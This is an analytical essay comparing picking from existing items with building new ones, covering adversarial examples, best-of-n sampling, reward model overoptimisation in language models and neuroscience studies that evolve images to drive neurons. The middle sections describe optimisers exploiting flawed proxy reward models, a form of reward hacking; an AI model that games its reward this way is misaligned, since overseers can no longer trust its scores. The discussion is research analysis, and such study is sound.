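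*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) set out this relation and tested it on neural networks. For CIFAR-10's small images, which have 3,072 numbers each, noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54, and a 1% error rate implies an error at distance 0.23. In three dimensions the same noise would have a length of only 0.17, so an attacker would gain little by choosing a direction.

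Their formula for the distance from the original picture to the nearest error assumes that the boundary is flat, that the noise is equally strong in all directions, and that the noise never changes the correct answer, so a noisy panda is still a panda. To test the formula on real classifiers, the researchers estimated the noise level that gives a 1% error rate for each test picture and used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. For most pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the distance they found was close to the predicted one. In one example, a classifier labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph as a miniature poodle. The formula predicts that the nearest "poodle" is at a distance of 0.246, and a search found one at 0.189. A search for any wrong label found one at 0.024.

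A curved boundary does not generally help the defender. Ford and colleagues use a theorem about Gaussian distributions, the isoperimetric inequality, which holds for a set of errors of any shape. If a model gets a fraction μ of pictures wrong under noise with standard deviation σ, at least half of the noisy pictures lie within −σ Φ⁻¹(μ) of an error, and a flat boundary keeps the errors as far away as possible. The theorem covers the noisy pictures but not the clean original, so the experiments are still needed. There was also an exception in the experiments. A model trained to resist attacks on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, had become more robust to small crafted changes without handling noise any better, because its behaviour was far from linear.

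The formula helps explain why crafted images have remained a problem while classifiers have got better at ordinary ones. Suppose engineers reduce the error rate under noise from 1% to 0.1%. Random search now needs ten times as many tries, but the nearest error has only moved from 2.33σ to 3.09σ. To double the original distance, they would have to reduce the error rate to about 1.6 in a million. These figures show how errors can become very rare and still be very close, though they don't apply directly to ImageNet-A, which contains photographs from the web rather than pictures with Gaussian noise.

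### Best-of-*n* sampling

Best-of-*n* sampling lies between searching over possible inputs and picking from a list. It can only choose among finished items, but a generator can keep making new ones as long as compute is available.

If an advertiser keeps the best of fifty machine-made jingles and the scores are Gaussian, the winner will on average score 2.2 standard deviations above the mean. It will also beat a single new jingle from the same model 50 times out of 51, or 98% of the time. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, prove that the win rate for the best of *n* samples is at most *n*/(*n* + 1). A high win rate mostly shows that the winner is better than average. Choosing from a thousand jingles would raise the rate to 99.9%, but the winner's average score would rise to only 3.2 standard deviations above the mean.

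Researchers often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to describe how far a method has moved a generator from its starting point. For each item the new method produces, they divide its probability under the new method by its probability under the old generator, then take the logarithm. The KL divergence is the average of these logarithms, measured in nats if the logarithm is natural.

For best-of-*n* the calculation is short if no two items have the same score. Give each item its rank *u* among all possible outputs, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The original generator produces all ranks equally often. The best of *n* draws has a rank below *u* only if all *n* draws do, which happens with probability *u*ⁿ, so its density is *nu*ⁿ⁻¹. Hence

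KL = ∫ *nu*ⁿ⁻¹ ln(*nu*ⁿ⁻¹) d*u* = ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For a million draws this comes to 12.8 nats.

Beirami and colleagues prove that the formula, which many papers used as an exact value, is only an upper limit on the divergence. In their example, a model has two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. After a few draws, best-of-*n* almost always returns the better one, so the divergence never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, while the formula's value keeps growing with *n*. The formula is nearly exact when the *n* draws are very unlikely to include the same output twice, as with long texts or videos.

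Divergence also limits how much any method can raise the average score. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) shows that if the original generator's scores have tails no fatter than a Gaussian's, the average score can rise by at most √(2σ² · KL), where σ measures the spread of the original scores. This limit applies to both best-of-*n* and reinforcement learning. In the simple Gaussian case with σ = 1, an average gain of 10 therefore requires at least 50 nats. A retrained generator can achieve this gain with exactly 50 nats by shifting all of its outputs in the direction of the weights. Best-of-*n* reaches 50 nats only at around 10²² draws.

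So best-of-*n* uses divergence efficiently, but each additional nat multiplies the number of draws by about 2.7. Divergence grows much faster with reinforcement learning. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) found that it rose roughly with the square of the number of training steps, because each step starts from the generator the previous step produced. They also found that reinforcement learning needed more nats than best-of-*n* for the same improvement, and noted that some changes to a generator add divergence without affecting its score. Reinforcement learning can still go much further, since running a few more steps takes far less compute than multiplying the number of draws.

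### When the score is only a proxy

All this assumes that the optimiser can measure the response it is optimising for. In practice it often uses a surrogate model, whose predictions only partly match how people respond.

In the Gaussian model, an imperfect surrogate reduces the real scores of picked and built items by the same proportion. Suppose the surrogate uses slightly wrong weights, so that its scores have a correlation of 0.7 with the real ones. The item it scores highest out of a million then has a real score of 0.7 × 4.9, or about 3.4, and the item built in 100 dimensions has a real score of 0.7 × 10, or 7, both 30% lower than with a perfect surrogate. Building loses more than picking only if the surrogate gets worse as items become less like those it learned from, as real surrogates do.

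Gao and colleagues measured this with language models. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model, which scores answers to prompts, in place of human judges. They had it pick the better answer in each of many pairs, then trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, to predict its choices. Finally, they optimised a language model's answers against the proxies and measured how the large model's score, which they called the "gold" score, changed.

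As optimisation continued, the proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose at first and later fell. With *D* now standing for the square root of the divergence, these formulas fitted the gold scores:

- best-of-*n*: *R* = *D*(α − β*D*)
- reinforcement learning: *R* = *D*(α − β ln *D*)

The constants α and β depend on the method and on the proxy. A larger proxy has a smaller β, so the gold score starts to fall later. The formula for best-of-*n* peaks at *D* = α/2β, after which further draws make the answer worse. The researchers chose this formula from results for up to 1,000 draws, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000 (about 10 nats). This is a better test than fitting the formula to those results afterwards.

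Per nat, reinforcement learning was slower than best-of-*n* both to raise the gold score and to lower it. The two methods looked more alike at equal proxy scores. Reinforcement learning had a bigger gap between proxy and gold at first, but it peaked at a higher gold score. So even with a flawed proxy, changing the generator achieved somewhat more than picking from its outputs, if training stopped in time. The result comes from one family of models, with a reward model in place of people, so it doesn't show how an actual audience would respond.

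Gao and colleagues attribute most of the later fall to proxies that had learned patterns that don't hold outside their training data. A proxy may learn that longer answers are better, which is true up to a point, and the optimiser then produces very long ones. Similarly, a video platform's surrogate might learn from clips with 10 to 30 cuts a minute that faster cutting holds viewers. An optimiser might then try 300 cuts a minute and produce something unwatchable. A ranker has less scope for this mistake because it can only choose from clips that people have already made and posted.

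Platforms can correct the surrogate by showing new items to viewers and retraining it on their responses. If an optimiser covers the same total distance *D* in *k* rounds, with fresh feedback for each, the fitted formula for reinforcement learning predicts a gold score that is higher by β*D* ln *k*. This assumes the constants stay the same from round to round, which the researchers did not test.

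Later work has mostly confirmed that the gold score rises and then falls. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods that train a language model on preferences without a separate reward model. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) derives conditions under which best-of-*n* with an imperfect proxy must eventually do harm, and proposes a way to choose a safer amount of optimisation.

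The most relevant successor is by Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, who asked how the possible gain depends on the amount of preference data. Their theory treats the true scores of different responses as independent Gaussian draws. With *M* comparisons and a divergence of *K* nats, the gain over the original generator then grows roughly as

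√min(ln *M*, *K*)

and neither more data nor more optimisation helps much without the other. If every comparison is relevant to the prompt in question, a million of them can improve the score by at most 5.4 standard deviations.

In the linear model, about a hundred exact measurements were enough for a gain of 10. The result is different when scores are independent, because measuring one response then gives no information about the others, and an optimiser can only pick the best response it has measured. It therefore matters whether linearity or independence is closer to the truth.

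Aouad and colleagues tested their law with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and up to 300,000 comparisons. The best gold score grew roughly as √ln *M*, as predicted. With noiseless labels, the curve accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation, though plain ln *M* fitted almost equally well for the smallest proxy. They conclude that reward optimisation resembles choosing among independent Gaussian draws.

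This result may be less bad for the builder than it looks, because both of the researchers' optimisation methods worked on a fixed pool of 8,192 responses per prompt. One picked the highest-scoring response and the other gave high-scoring responses more weight. Neither could generate new responses, and if the scores are Gaussian, even a perfect proxy could gain only about 3.8 standard deviations from such a pool. The theory also assumes that all the comparisons are chosen in advance, so it leaves out closed-loop search, in which earlier responses determine what to try next. The researchers list policy training and adaptive data collection as future work.

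### Heavy tails

If the scores of existing items have heavy tails, lengthening the list helps much more. In a Pareto distribution with an exponent of 1.5, the chance of exceeding a level *t* is *t*^(−1.5) for *t* above 1, so the best of *N* items scores about *N*^(2/3). Making the list a hundred times longer multiplies the top score by about 21. With Gaussian scores, going from a million items to a hundred million multiplies it by only about 1.2. In a Pareto list of a million, the best item scores around 10,000, more than 6,000 times the median score.

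The tail's effect on the comparison depends on where the tail comes from. It may come from a steeply rising response. Suppose each additional unit of the weighted sum multiplies the time people spend on a clip by ten. The times will be extremely unequal, but the order of the clips stays the same, so it still takes 10²³ picks to match the item built in 100 dimensions. The builder's lead in time spent becomes far larger.

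A few natural items may also be extraordinary themselves, like footage of an airliner landing on a river. A builder who has to keep to the size of a typical item may then be unable to match the best item on a long list, in which case picking from the list works better. The very uneven view counts on real platforms reveal little about how extreme one viewer's strongest responses are, because they add up the choices of many people.

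Heavy tails also weaken the limit on how much a given divergence can raise the average score. Mroueh shows that with somewhat fatter tails, the maximum gain has an extra term proportional to the divergence. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that with heavy tails there is no limit. A generator can raise its average score by any amount with almost no divergence if it very rarely produces an extremely high-scoring item and otherwise behaves normally.

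This becomes a problem for the optimiser when the heavy tail is in the surrogate's errors. The highest-scoring items are then mostly ones the surrogate has badly overrated. Kwa and colleagues show that the proxy score can then grow without limit while the true value is no better than before. If the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value, and the true value has no ceiling, more optimisation keeps increasing the true value. Picking from a list by accepting only items above a very high proxy score has the same two outcomes.

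The reward models they tested seemed to have light tails. They also tried to craft high-scoring text for one of these models, Starling 7B-alpha, using a search that relied on gradients to decide which tokens to swap. After 1,000 rounds, the best text scored 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for a chat model's ordinary outputs. This was a modest gain, and the chat model would produce that text with a probability of only about e^(−1340). Choosing among the chat model's ordinary outputs would have raised the score far more for the same divergence. Crafting therefore doesn't automatically do well, even with gradients. Text may be especially hard to craft because a word, unlike a pixel, can't change by a small amount.

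### Ceilings

Many responses have an upper limit. For example, the share of a clip that a viewer watches can't exceed 100%.

If the best existing items already reach the maximum score, building a new one adds nothing. Suppose that one clip in a thousand holds a particular viewer to the end. A pool of 10,000 random clips will almost certainly contain at least one, and a ranker that can recognise it gets the full score. A built clip would get the same score, even if the weighted sum behind it were twice as high. The ranker needs a long series of such clips to fill an evening, but a pool of twenty billion would contain about twenty million.

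So the gap in the simple model matters only while it is possible to score higher than the best existing items. How much higher depends partly on the measure. The share of a clip that someone watches soon reaches its maximum, whereas the total time someone spends in an app over a year can rise much further, though it is still limited by the hours in a day.

### How many dimensions a generator can vary

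In the builder's score of √*d*, *d* counts only the dimensions that he can adjust and that affect the response, which may be far fewer than the number of pixels. Suppose a viewer responds equally to 1,000 features and a generator controls only 100 of them. If it moves each of these by one standard deviation in the right direction, the gain is 100/√1,000, or about 3.2. Picking the best clip from a list of a thousand gains about as much. The generator can still reach 10, but only by moving each of its features by 3.2 standard deviations, which starts to make the clip look unusual.

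Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, measured this effect on classifiers. They let projected gradient descent change only a random selection of the numbers in a picture and recorded how often the attack succeeded. When they limited the change to each number, success depended on that limit multiplied by the share of numbers the attack could change. When they limited the overall length of the change, success depended on the limit multiplied by the square root of that share. To succeed as often as an attacker who controls the whole picture, one who controls a tenth of it therefore needs a limit ten times as large in the first case and about three times as large in the second. Success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10% of the numbers, and 10% of an ordinary photograph is still some 15,000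 numbers.

A generator's restrictions are not random, however, because it has learned to produce realistic pictures, and many adversarial changes make a picture unrealistic. *When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) studied this on an artificial classification task where the set of possible pictures was known exactly. Unrestricted attacks found errors almost everywhere, many of them obvious mistakes. Restricting attacks to possible pictures cut adversarial errors by 90%, and the remaining errors were mostly close calls that people would find difficult too. If this holds for realistic video, a generator that can only make plausible clips loses much of the advantage that crafting has on raw pixels.

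*Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations* (2022), however, starts from the observation that many black-box attacks succeed with few queries while searching only a small number of dimensions, such as those that describe the broad, smooth patterns in a picture. Godfrey and colleagues also note that a well-chosen set of dimensions probably works better than the random ones they tested. It therefore matters which features a generator can vary as well as how many.

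The BigGAN search by Reznik and colleagues adjusted 130 numbers and used about 11,000 pictures in a full run. If the scores were Gaussian, the best of 11,000 random pictures would score about 3.9. If the response were also linear in those 130 numbers, the best picture of ordinary size would score √130, or about 11.4. No real classifier is linear over such a range, so 11.4 is not a forecast of what the search achieved. But the gap suggests that even a generator with a few hundred useful controls can, in principle, produce pictures that score well above the best of its random outputs.

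## Do synthesised stimuli drive the brain harder than the best ones found?

Images synthesised for a single neuron in a monkey's brain have often excited it more than any photograph the researchers tried, though they rarely tried more than a few thousand. In people the difference is much smaller. Photographs picked from an archive of 72,000 drove two of three target brain regions about as strongly as synthetic images did, and drove the third more strongly.

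These experiments bear on the third premise of the argument about feeds, that people have weaknesses comparable to a classifier's. They test it more directly than attacks on classifiers can, because they measure responses to both selected and synthesised images in the same living subjects. However, they measure brain activity, not attention.

### Evolving an image for one artificial neuron

A neuron signals by firing spikes, which are brief electrical pulses. An electrode beside it picks them up, so a researcher can show an image and take the number of spikes in the next fraction of a second as its score. Neuroscientists have traditionally chosen the images by intuition, earlier findings and luck. XDream builds them instead, in a loop with three parts:

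1. A generator turns a code of 4,096 numbers into a picture. The usual one, DeePSim, learned from more than a million ImageNet photographs to reconstruct pictures from the activity inside a classifier.
2. The neuron responds to the picture, and the system records the response as a single number.
3. A genetic algorithm ranks the codes by their responses and makes new codes from the successful ones by mixing and random change.

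If the codes had only four numbers, and (2, 5, 1, 0) and (4, 1, 3, 2) both scored well, the mixing step might join the first half of one to the second half of the other, giving (2, 5, 3, 2). A random change might then turn the 5 into 5.4. The generator draws the new picture, the neuron responds, and the loop repeats. This loop is procedure 3, with black-box access to the neuron.

Xiao and Kreiman (2020), in *XDream*, tested the loop on artificial neurons, single units inside image classifiers. This let them score all 1,431,167 photographs in their copy of ImageNet on the same target. Showing that many photographs to a monkey at four per second would take about a hundred hours.

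One target was the unit that the classifier CaffeNet uses to detect goldfish. The best of 10,000 random photographs gave it an activation of 30.67. The best in the whole archive, a picture of a goldfish, gave 40.55. XDream tested 10,000 synthesised images, in 500 rounds of 20, and ended with one that gave 72.42. Using 143 times as many photographs raised the top activation by about a third, while XDream more than doubled it with the same number of images as the random sample. Most of XDream's improvement came in the first 300 rounds.

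The archive was a demanding comparison because it included the goldfish photographs on which CaffeNet was trained. Xiao and Kreiman also tested 100 units from each of four layers in seven networks, and in 26 of the 28 layers the evolved images activated the units significantly more than the best photograph in the archive did. The exceptions were the early layers of Inception-v3 and Inception-ResNet-v2, where the evolved images had no significant advantage even over the best of 10,000 random photographs. The simplicity of the patterns that early layers respond to, such as edges, may partly explain this, since choosing from existing photographs works well when only a few dimensions matter. It can't be the whole explanation, because the evolved images did better in the early layers of the other five networks.

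Unlike artificial neurons, real ones give a different number of spikes each time the same picture appears. Xiao and Kreiman imitated this by drawing each response at random around its true value, with about 20 spikes for a good picture. The search still beat random photographs in four of the five layers they tested, the exception being CaffeNet's output layer, where the goldfish unit is. It beat the entire archive in only two layers. With much more noise, it still found a picture better than anything in the archive for around half of the units outside the deepest layer.

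Noise also changed which algorithm worked best. When responses were exact, a method that estimates gradients from tiny changes to the code did better than the genetic algorithm in the deeper layers. When responses were noisy, it often failed, because these changes affect the response so little that noise easily hides the difference.

A search that began from the 20 best photographs in the archive ended up driving the deeper layers somewhat harder than one that began from random codes. Starting from mediocre photographs did not help. Someone with a very large library and a generator therefore has some reason to use both.

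### Monkey neurons

In *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019) ran the loop on living neurons, mostly in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing where many neurons respond to complex things such as faces and hands. They had first tested the method on artificial units, where the evolved image activated a "honeycomb" unit about 40% more than the best ImageNet photograph did, compared with 79% more for the goldfish unit.

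Each experiment started from 40 random grey textures. In every later round, the researchers kept the ten best codes and added 30 new ones. The monkey looked at a fixation point while each picture appeared for a tenth of a second. Sessions lasted one to three hours, which allowed up to 250 rounds. For comparison, the researchers mixed in reference images of faces, body parts, places and simple line drawings.

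They did this 46 times in six monkeys. In 45 of the experiments, the response to the synthetic images changed significantly over the session, and the average gain per animal ranged from 25 to 84 spikes per second. The highest response to a synthetic image differed significantly from the highest response to a natural one in 25 experiments. The synthetic image produced the higher response in 24 of these, and the natural image did in one. The other 21 experiments showed no significant difference.

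One neuron's response to the synthetic images rose by about 51 spikes per second over the session, while its response to the reference images fell by about 15, presumably because it had adapted to them. Three separate searches on different days each produced a brown shape on a plain background, topped by a smaller pink or brown patch with dark spots. Two days after the first search, the researchers tested the neuron with 2,550 natural images and the top synthetic image from each round. Five of the ten natural images that drove it hardest showed the head and torso of a monkey. The synthetic images from later rounds still drove it harder than those from earlier ones. The retest is useful because the highest of many noisy readings is partly due to luck, which doesn't carry over to a second measurement.

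The researchers also tested another site on 2,550 photographs, and there the photographs drove a stronger response than the evolved images. The site responded most to pictures of a member of the animal-care staff who visited the monkeys every day in a mask and gown. The margin was only four spikes per second, or 3.7% of the site's maximum rate, and the evolved images had come to look somewhat like the same person. Although this is only one site, it illustrates that a brain can respond strongly to things that matter in one animal's life, which a generator not trained on them can produce only by trial and error.

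Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo (2019), in *Neural Population Control via Deep Image Synthesis*, used a surrogate model instead of a live loop. They recorded how sites in monkey V4, an area about midway through the visual system, responded to a set of images, and fitted a model that predicts each site's response from the activity inside AlexNet. They then synthesised new images with a high predicted response and showed them to the monkeys. These images pushed the targeted sites' activity beyond the levels that occur naturally. They could also control many sites partly independently of one another, though they described the method as "not yet perfect".

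The natural response levels came from a small set of images. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize* reuses the recordings and reports that the naturalistic set contained 640 grey-scale images from three monkeys' sessions. Each image showed one of 64 computer-rendered objects in front of a random natural scene. Averaging over at least 31 showings made the measurements reliable, but the set leaves out most of what a camera can record.

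### Would a longer list of photographs have caught up?

The monkey experiments compare synthesised images with the best of hundreds or thousands of images, whereas a platform chooses from billions. If a neuron's responses to photographs were Gaussian, the strongest response among 2,550 photographs would on average be 3.5 standard deviations above the mean. The strongest among 1.2 million would be 4.9 above it, or 40% further from the mean. A synthesised image that beats the best of 2,550 photographs by less than that margin might therefore lose to the best of 1.2 million.

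The Gaussian assumption probably favours synthesis too much. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) report in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons* that some neurons in V4 and in V1, the first visual area of the cortex, respond in a graded way to most photographs, while others respond strongly to very few. They drew the line between these types at roughly the skewness of an exponential distribution. For a neuron with exponentially distributed responses, the same lengthening of the list would raise the top response by 83% instead of 40%, again measured from the average. Firing rates are limited, so the real increase would be smaller for many neurons. Still, synthesised images may lead the best of 2,550 photographs partly because the list is short. The results from artificial units suggest that this doesn't explain the whole lead, since evolved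 images beat 1.4 million photographs there.

Karantzas and colleagues came close to answering this question for real neurons. They trained "digital twins", networks that predict how each recorded neuron would respond to any image, and kept 443 neurons in V1 and 205 in V4 whose twins predicted well. For each neuron that responded in a graded way, they used gradients to synthesise the most exciting image and picked the top-scoring photographs from 1.2 million in ImageNet. They gave all the images the same overall contrast within the part of the scene that the neuron responds to, so that a synthetic image couldn't score higher simply by being more vivid.

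The researchers asked what excites and what suppresses a neuron, and they compared the synthetic images with the top photographs only by rank. A separately trained model placed both sets in the highest percentiles of 200,000 naturalistic images. An image that drives a neuron slightly harder than all 200,000 has the same rank as one that drives it twice as hard as the best of them, so the comparison doesn't show how large the gap is. The researchers also did not show the synthetic images to the animals. The predicted gap would be easy to calculate from the neurons' digital twins, and testing both sets in a monkey would be only slightly harder.

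In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, a recent experiment on mice, synthetic images drove neurons much harder than patches of natural photographs did. This comparison has a different limitation. The researchers chose the patches for their pixel similarity to each neuron's best synthetic image, not for how strongly they excited the neuron. The patches are therefore a good control for the study's own question, but a weak test of whether synthetic images drive neurons harder than the best natural ones.

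### A free generator and a realistic one

A generator limits what a search can find. Wang and Ponce (2026), in *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds*, measured how much this matters by using the same neuron's responses to guide two searches at once. One search used DeePSim, which makes texture-like pictures that rarely contain a whole object. The other used BigGAN, which makes realistic pictures of single objects from a code of 256 numbers and was also used to search for pictures on which hardened classifiers disagree. BigGAN's pictures are much closer to ImageNet, with a Fréchet Inception Distance of about 10, compared with 197 for DeePSim. But DeePSim is more flexible. It can copy a random photograph far more closely than BigGAN, which tends to draw an object whatever the target.

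The researchers kept 154 sessions from two monkeys and showed pictures from the two searches in a random mix, so that a tired monkey or a drifting electrode would affect both equally. They counted a search as successful if it raised the neuron's firing significantly (*p* < 0.01).

| Area | Successful searches, DeePSim | Successful searches, BigGAN |
|---|---|---|
| V1 | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| V4 | 37 of 38 | 20 of 38 |
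| Posterior inferotemporal cortex | 67 of 106 | 65 of 106 |

The final responses had the same pattern. In V4, when both searches worked, the DeePSim images reached an average of 90% of the session's peak response and the BigGAN images reached 78%. In posterior inferotemporal cortex, both reached 82%.

BigGAN's first pictures, made before any feedback, excited neurons in all three areas more than DeePSim's did, but DeePSim overtook it in V1 and V4 within a few rounds. Realism therefore helps a generator when its pictures aren't optimised, but can limit it once feedback steers it. Kindermans and Staats likewise found that restricting attacks to possible pictures weakened them. In the neuron experiments, however, the restriction did not measurably reduce responses at the later stage of the visual system.

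Tests on artificial networks would have wrongly predicted this result. Wang and Ponce ran the same pair of searches on units in image classifiers, and DeePSim won in every layer, including the last one, which names objects. The gap narrowed in deeper layers but never closed, whereas in the monkeys it closed at the stage nearer to recognising things. This result about crafted inputs therefore held for classifiers but not for the brain at that stage. The two generators differ in design and training as well as in realism, so the experiment can't show which difference matters.

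The pictures suggest why a realistic image can do as well there. For one neuron, DeePSim produced a curved brown surface and BigGAN produced a bird-like animal standing on grass, and the two excited it about equally. Both pictures contained a curved edge, which in the second was the animal's neck. If a neuron responds to a small feature of this kind, any photograph with that feature in the right place will excite it.

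Wang and Ponce also tested something close to the linear model, in which the response keeps rising as long as the builder moves an item in the right direction. After BigGAN searches in four monkeys, they varied the final image along 10 to 20 independent directions and measured how the neuron responded. When the search had raised firing strongly, 52% of the curves with a clear effect were bell-shaped and only 12% rose or fell steadily. After weak searches, 25% were bell-shaped and 36% rose or fell steadily. So a neuron's response can look linear while the search is far from the peak, but once the search reaches the peak, moving further in that direction gains nothing. A score of √*d* with no upper limit is therefore too optimistic for a single neuron.

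### Six people in a scanner

Researchers can rarely put electrodes into human brains, so they often use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) instead. It measures changes in blood oxygen, which lag behind neural activity. Each measurement covers a few millimetres of tissue containing a very large number of neurons.

*Human brain responses are modulated when exposed to optimized natural images* (Gu, Jamison and colleagues, 2023) compared selected photographs with synthetic images in people, targeting three brain regions that respond especially to faces, bodies and written words respectively. The researchers used an existing dataset in which eight people had each viewed 9,000 to 10,000 photographs in a scanner. They fitted a model of each person's responses and averaged the eight predictions. For each region, they used the averaged predictions to select the 40 photographs with the highest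 predicted response out of 72,000, and to steer the image generator BigGAN toward 40 synthetic images with high predicted responses. They also added 40 photographs and 40 synthetic images with average predicted responses for each region, then showed all 480 images to six new people.

In every target region, the photographs chosen for a high response and the images synthesised for one both produced a higher response than the average images did. The top synthetic images did not differ significantly from the top photographs in the face and body regions, and they did worse in the word region. Results were mixed in neighbouring regions that the researchers had not targeted directly. Synthetic images did better in a face region at the front of the temporal lobe and in a second body region, while photographs did better in another face region and another word region.

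The six people's responses to the same image differed considerably, with pairwise correlations from 0 to 0.35. The researchers therefore fitted a model to each person's responses from the first session and invited everyone back for another session, which targeted only the main face region. Each person saw 32 synthetic images and 32 photographs chosen for them, along with some chosen for the other participants and some from the first session.

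Personalisation had no reliable effect in the target region. In three later face regions, synthetic images made for a person produced higher responses in that person than those made for other participants. After correction for multiple tests, they produced higher responses than the group's synthetic images in only one region. Personalised photographs gave no benefit in any region, and in one face region they produced lower responses than the group's photographs. Neither photographs nor synthetic images were consistently better when both were personalised, as in the earlier comparison. Responses to the two were similar in the target region, higher for photographs in one later region, and higher for synthetic images in the region at the front of the temporal lobe, by about a tenth of a standard deviation.

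Personalisation helped only synthetic images, which is interesting for the argument about feeds because much of that argument concerns the prospect of items made for a single viewer. Gu and colleagues suggest that an iterative search can fit an individual better than a choice from a fixed set can. The study had only six people and the effects were small, so this is at most a hint.

### Why the gap is smaller in people

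The human experiment differs from the others in almost every respect.

| Experiment | Target | Images to pick from | Source of feedback | Built against picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and Kreiman | Units in classifiers | 1.4 million | The unit itself | Ahead in 26 of 28 layers |
| Ponce and colleagues | Monkey inferotemporal cortex | A reference set, and 2,550 for some sites | The neuron itself | Ahead in 24 of 46 experiments, behind in 1 |
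| Bashivan and colleagues | Monkey V4 | 640 | A model of each site | Above natural levels |
| Gu and colleagues | Human brain regions | 72,000 | A model of other people, later of the same person | Level in 2 target regions, behind in 1 |

The larger pool of photographs explains little. Gu and colleagues showed the top 40 of their 72,000, which average about 3.5 standard deviations above the mean if scores are Gaussian. That is no better than the single best of 2,550, which was compared with the synthesised stimuli at some of the monkey sites.

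The source of feedback matters more. The monkey experiments measured a neuron's response to each picture within a second and used those responses to create the next round. Gu and colleagues had to design all their images in advance, because updating them during a scan would be difficult, and they name this as a possible reason for their weaker effects. They therefore depended on a model's predictions. The better the model predicted a person's responses, the more that person's responses to the top images differed from their responses to the average ones. However, the model was about as accurate for synthetic images as for photographs, with only a slight, non-significant difference in favour of photographs. Its errors therefore probably weakened the effects of both kinds of image and made any difference between them harder to detect, but probably didn't hide a large advantage for synthetic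 images. Bashivan and colleagues also relied on a model and still exceeded natural response levels, but they had fitted it to the same sites they later tested.

Coarse measurement has a similar effect to an imperfect surrogate. If a region's response is the average of many neurons that each follow the linear model with their own weights, the neurons' differences partly cancel out. Picked and built scores then fall by the same proportion, so the gap between them shrinks while the scanner noise stays the same.

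The choice of regions may matter even more. The neurons in a face region share a response to faces, and an ordinary photograph of a face already contains what they respond to. The best photographs may therefore already produce close to the strongest response the region can give. Gu and colleagues similarly remark that natural images should suit regions known for responding to common things. They expect synthesis to do better with an arbitrary patch of brain tissue, whose best image might be something that no collection of photographs contains, such as a zebra riding a bicycle.

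Their generator was certainly a handicap in the word region. BigGAN can't generate text, so it produced speedometers, bottles and watches with illegible marks, while the top photographs included readable road signs. The researchers had also set it to favour fidelity over variety. Wang and Ponce's results suggest that this restriction would matter a lot in early visual areas and little in later ones, so it is a weaker explanation for the tie in the face region.

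Another possibility is that higher brain areas are harder to drive. DeePSim's success rate in monkeys fell from V1 to inferotemporal cortex. But in people, the face region at the top of the hierarchy was the one that responded more strongly to synthetic images in both sessions. Gu and colleagues think the slightly odd faces may have been more novel and demanded more attention. If so, the synthetic images had an advantage because they were strange, and it might fade as people get used to them.

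On balance, the tie is weak evidence against a large gap in people. A closed loop with a modern generator and a target other than faces, bodies or words could well give a different result. Gu and colleagues mention that surgeons sometimes place electrodes on the brains of neurological patients. Recording from those electrodes would also remove much of the measurement problem.

### Why a strong response is not attention

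The goldfish unit's activation of 72.42 means that the classifier has very strong evidence for a goldfish, not that it finds the picture interesting. Similarly, the firing of a neuron in the visual cortex helps to represent what is in front of the eyes. Someone may instantly recognise a newsreader's face, with vigorous activity in every face region, and look away because they don't care for that newsreader.

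The experiments also fixed the subjects' attention by design, so the results can't show which images they would have chosen to look at. The monkeys had to hold their gaze within a small window around a point, and they saw each picture for a tenth of a second. The people in the scanner had to look at a central dot and press a button whenever an image appeared twice, and they saw each picture for two seconds. A feed, by contrast, has to keep somebody watching for minutes or hours.

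Visual neurons also don't all respond to an image in the same direction. Karantzas and colleagues found that an image which strongly excites one neuron often excites some of its neighbours and suppresses others below their resting rate. An image can therefore drive one neuron to its maximum while activity in the area as a whole stays quite ordinary. We can infer very little from that neuron's response about later stages, where the brain weighs whether something is worth more time.

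A search could also aim at those later stages. Xiao and Kreiman say their loop can use any numerical score that depends on the image and is available in real time. When the work on V4 appeared, Bashivan said that his team was extending its model to the inferotemporal cortex, which feeds into the amygdala, a structure involved in processing emotions. Medical Xpress' *Study shows that artificial neural networks can be used* (2019) reports that he hoped a good model of the neurons behind emotions might one day help people with mood disorders. Such a model would also interest anyone who wanted to test Karpathy's worry about images that reach the brain's reward systems.

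Jang and Kragel (2025), in *Understanding Human Amygdala Function with Artificial Neural Networks*, used scans of 20 people watching the film *500 Days of Summer* to fit models that predict amygdala activity from its frames. They then evolved synthetic images to maximise the predicted activity, 80 for the whole amygdala and 80 for each of its four parts. The images activated the models they were made for, but the researchers did not show them to people.

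The models also predicted brain activity very poorly. The average correlation between predicted and measured activity was about 0.05 in the amygdala, compared with 0.22 in early visual cortex. Part of the shortfall comes from scanner noise, which lowers the measured correlation but not a person's real response to an image. But if the true correlation were close to 0.05, an image built using such a model would produce only about a twentieth of the predicted gain in a real viewer.

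## Can crafted inputs change what people perceive or choose?

Crafted inputs have changed which objects people report seeing and which of two options they prefer. Nearly invisible changes to a picture have an effect about two percentage points above chance. When researchers make larger changes using a network whose vision is closer to a person's, most people give the answer the researchers intended. But none of the main experiments compared a crafted input with the best one found by searching existing material. They are therefore much stronger evidence for the premise that people have weaknesses comparable to a classifier's than for a difference in effect between crafted and selected inputs.

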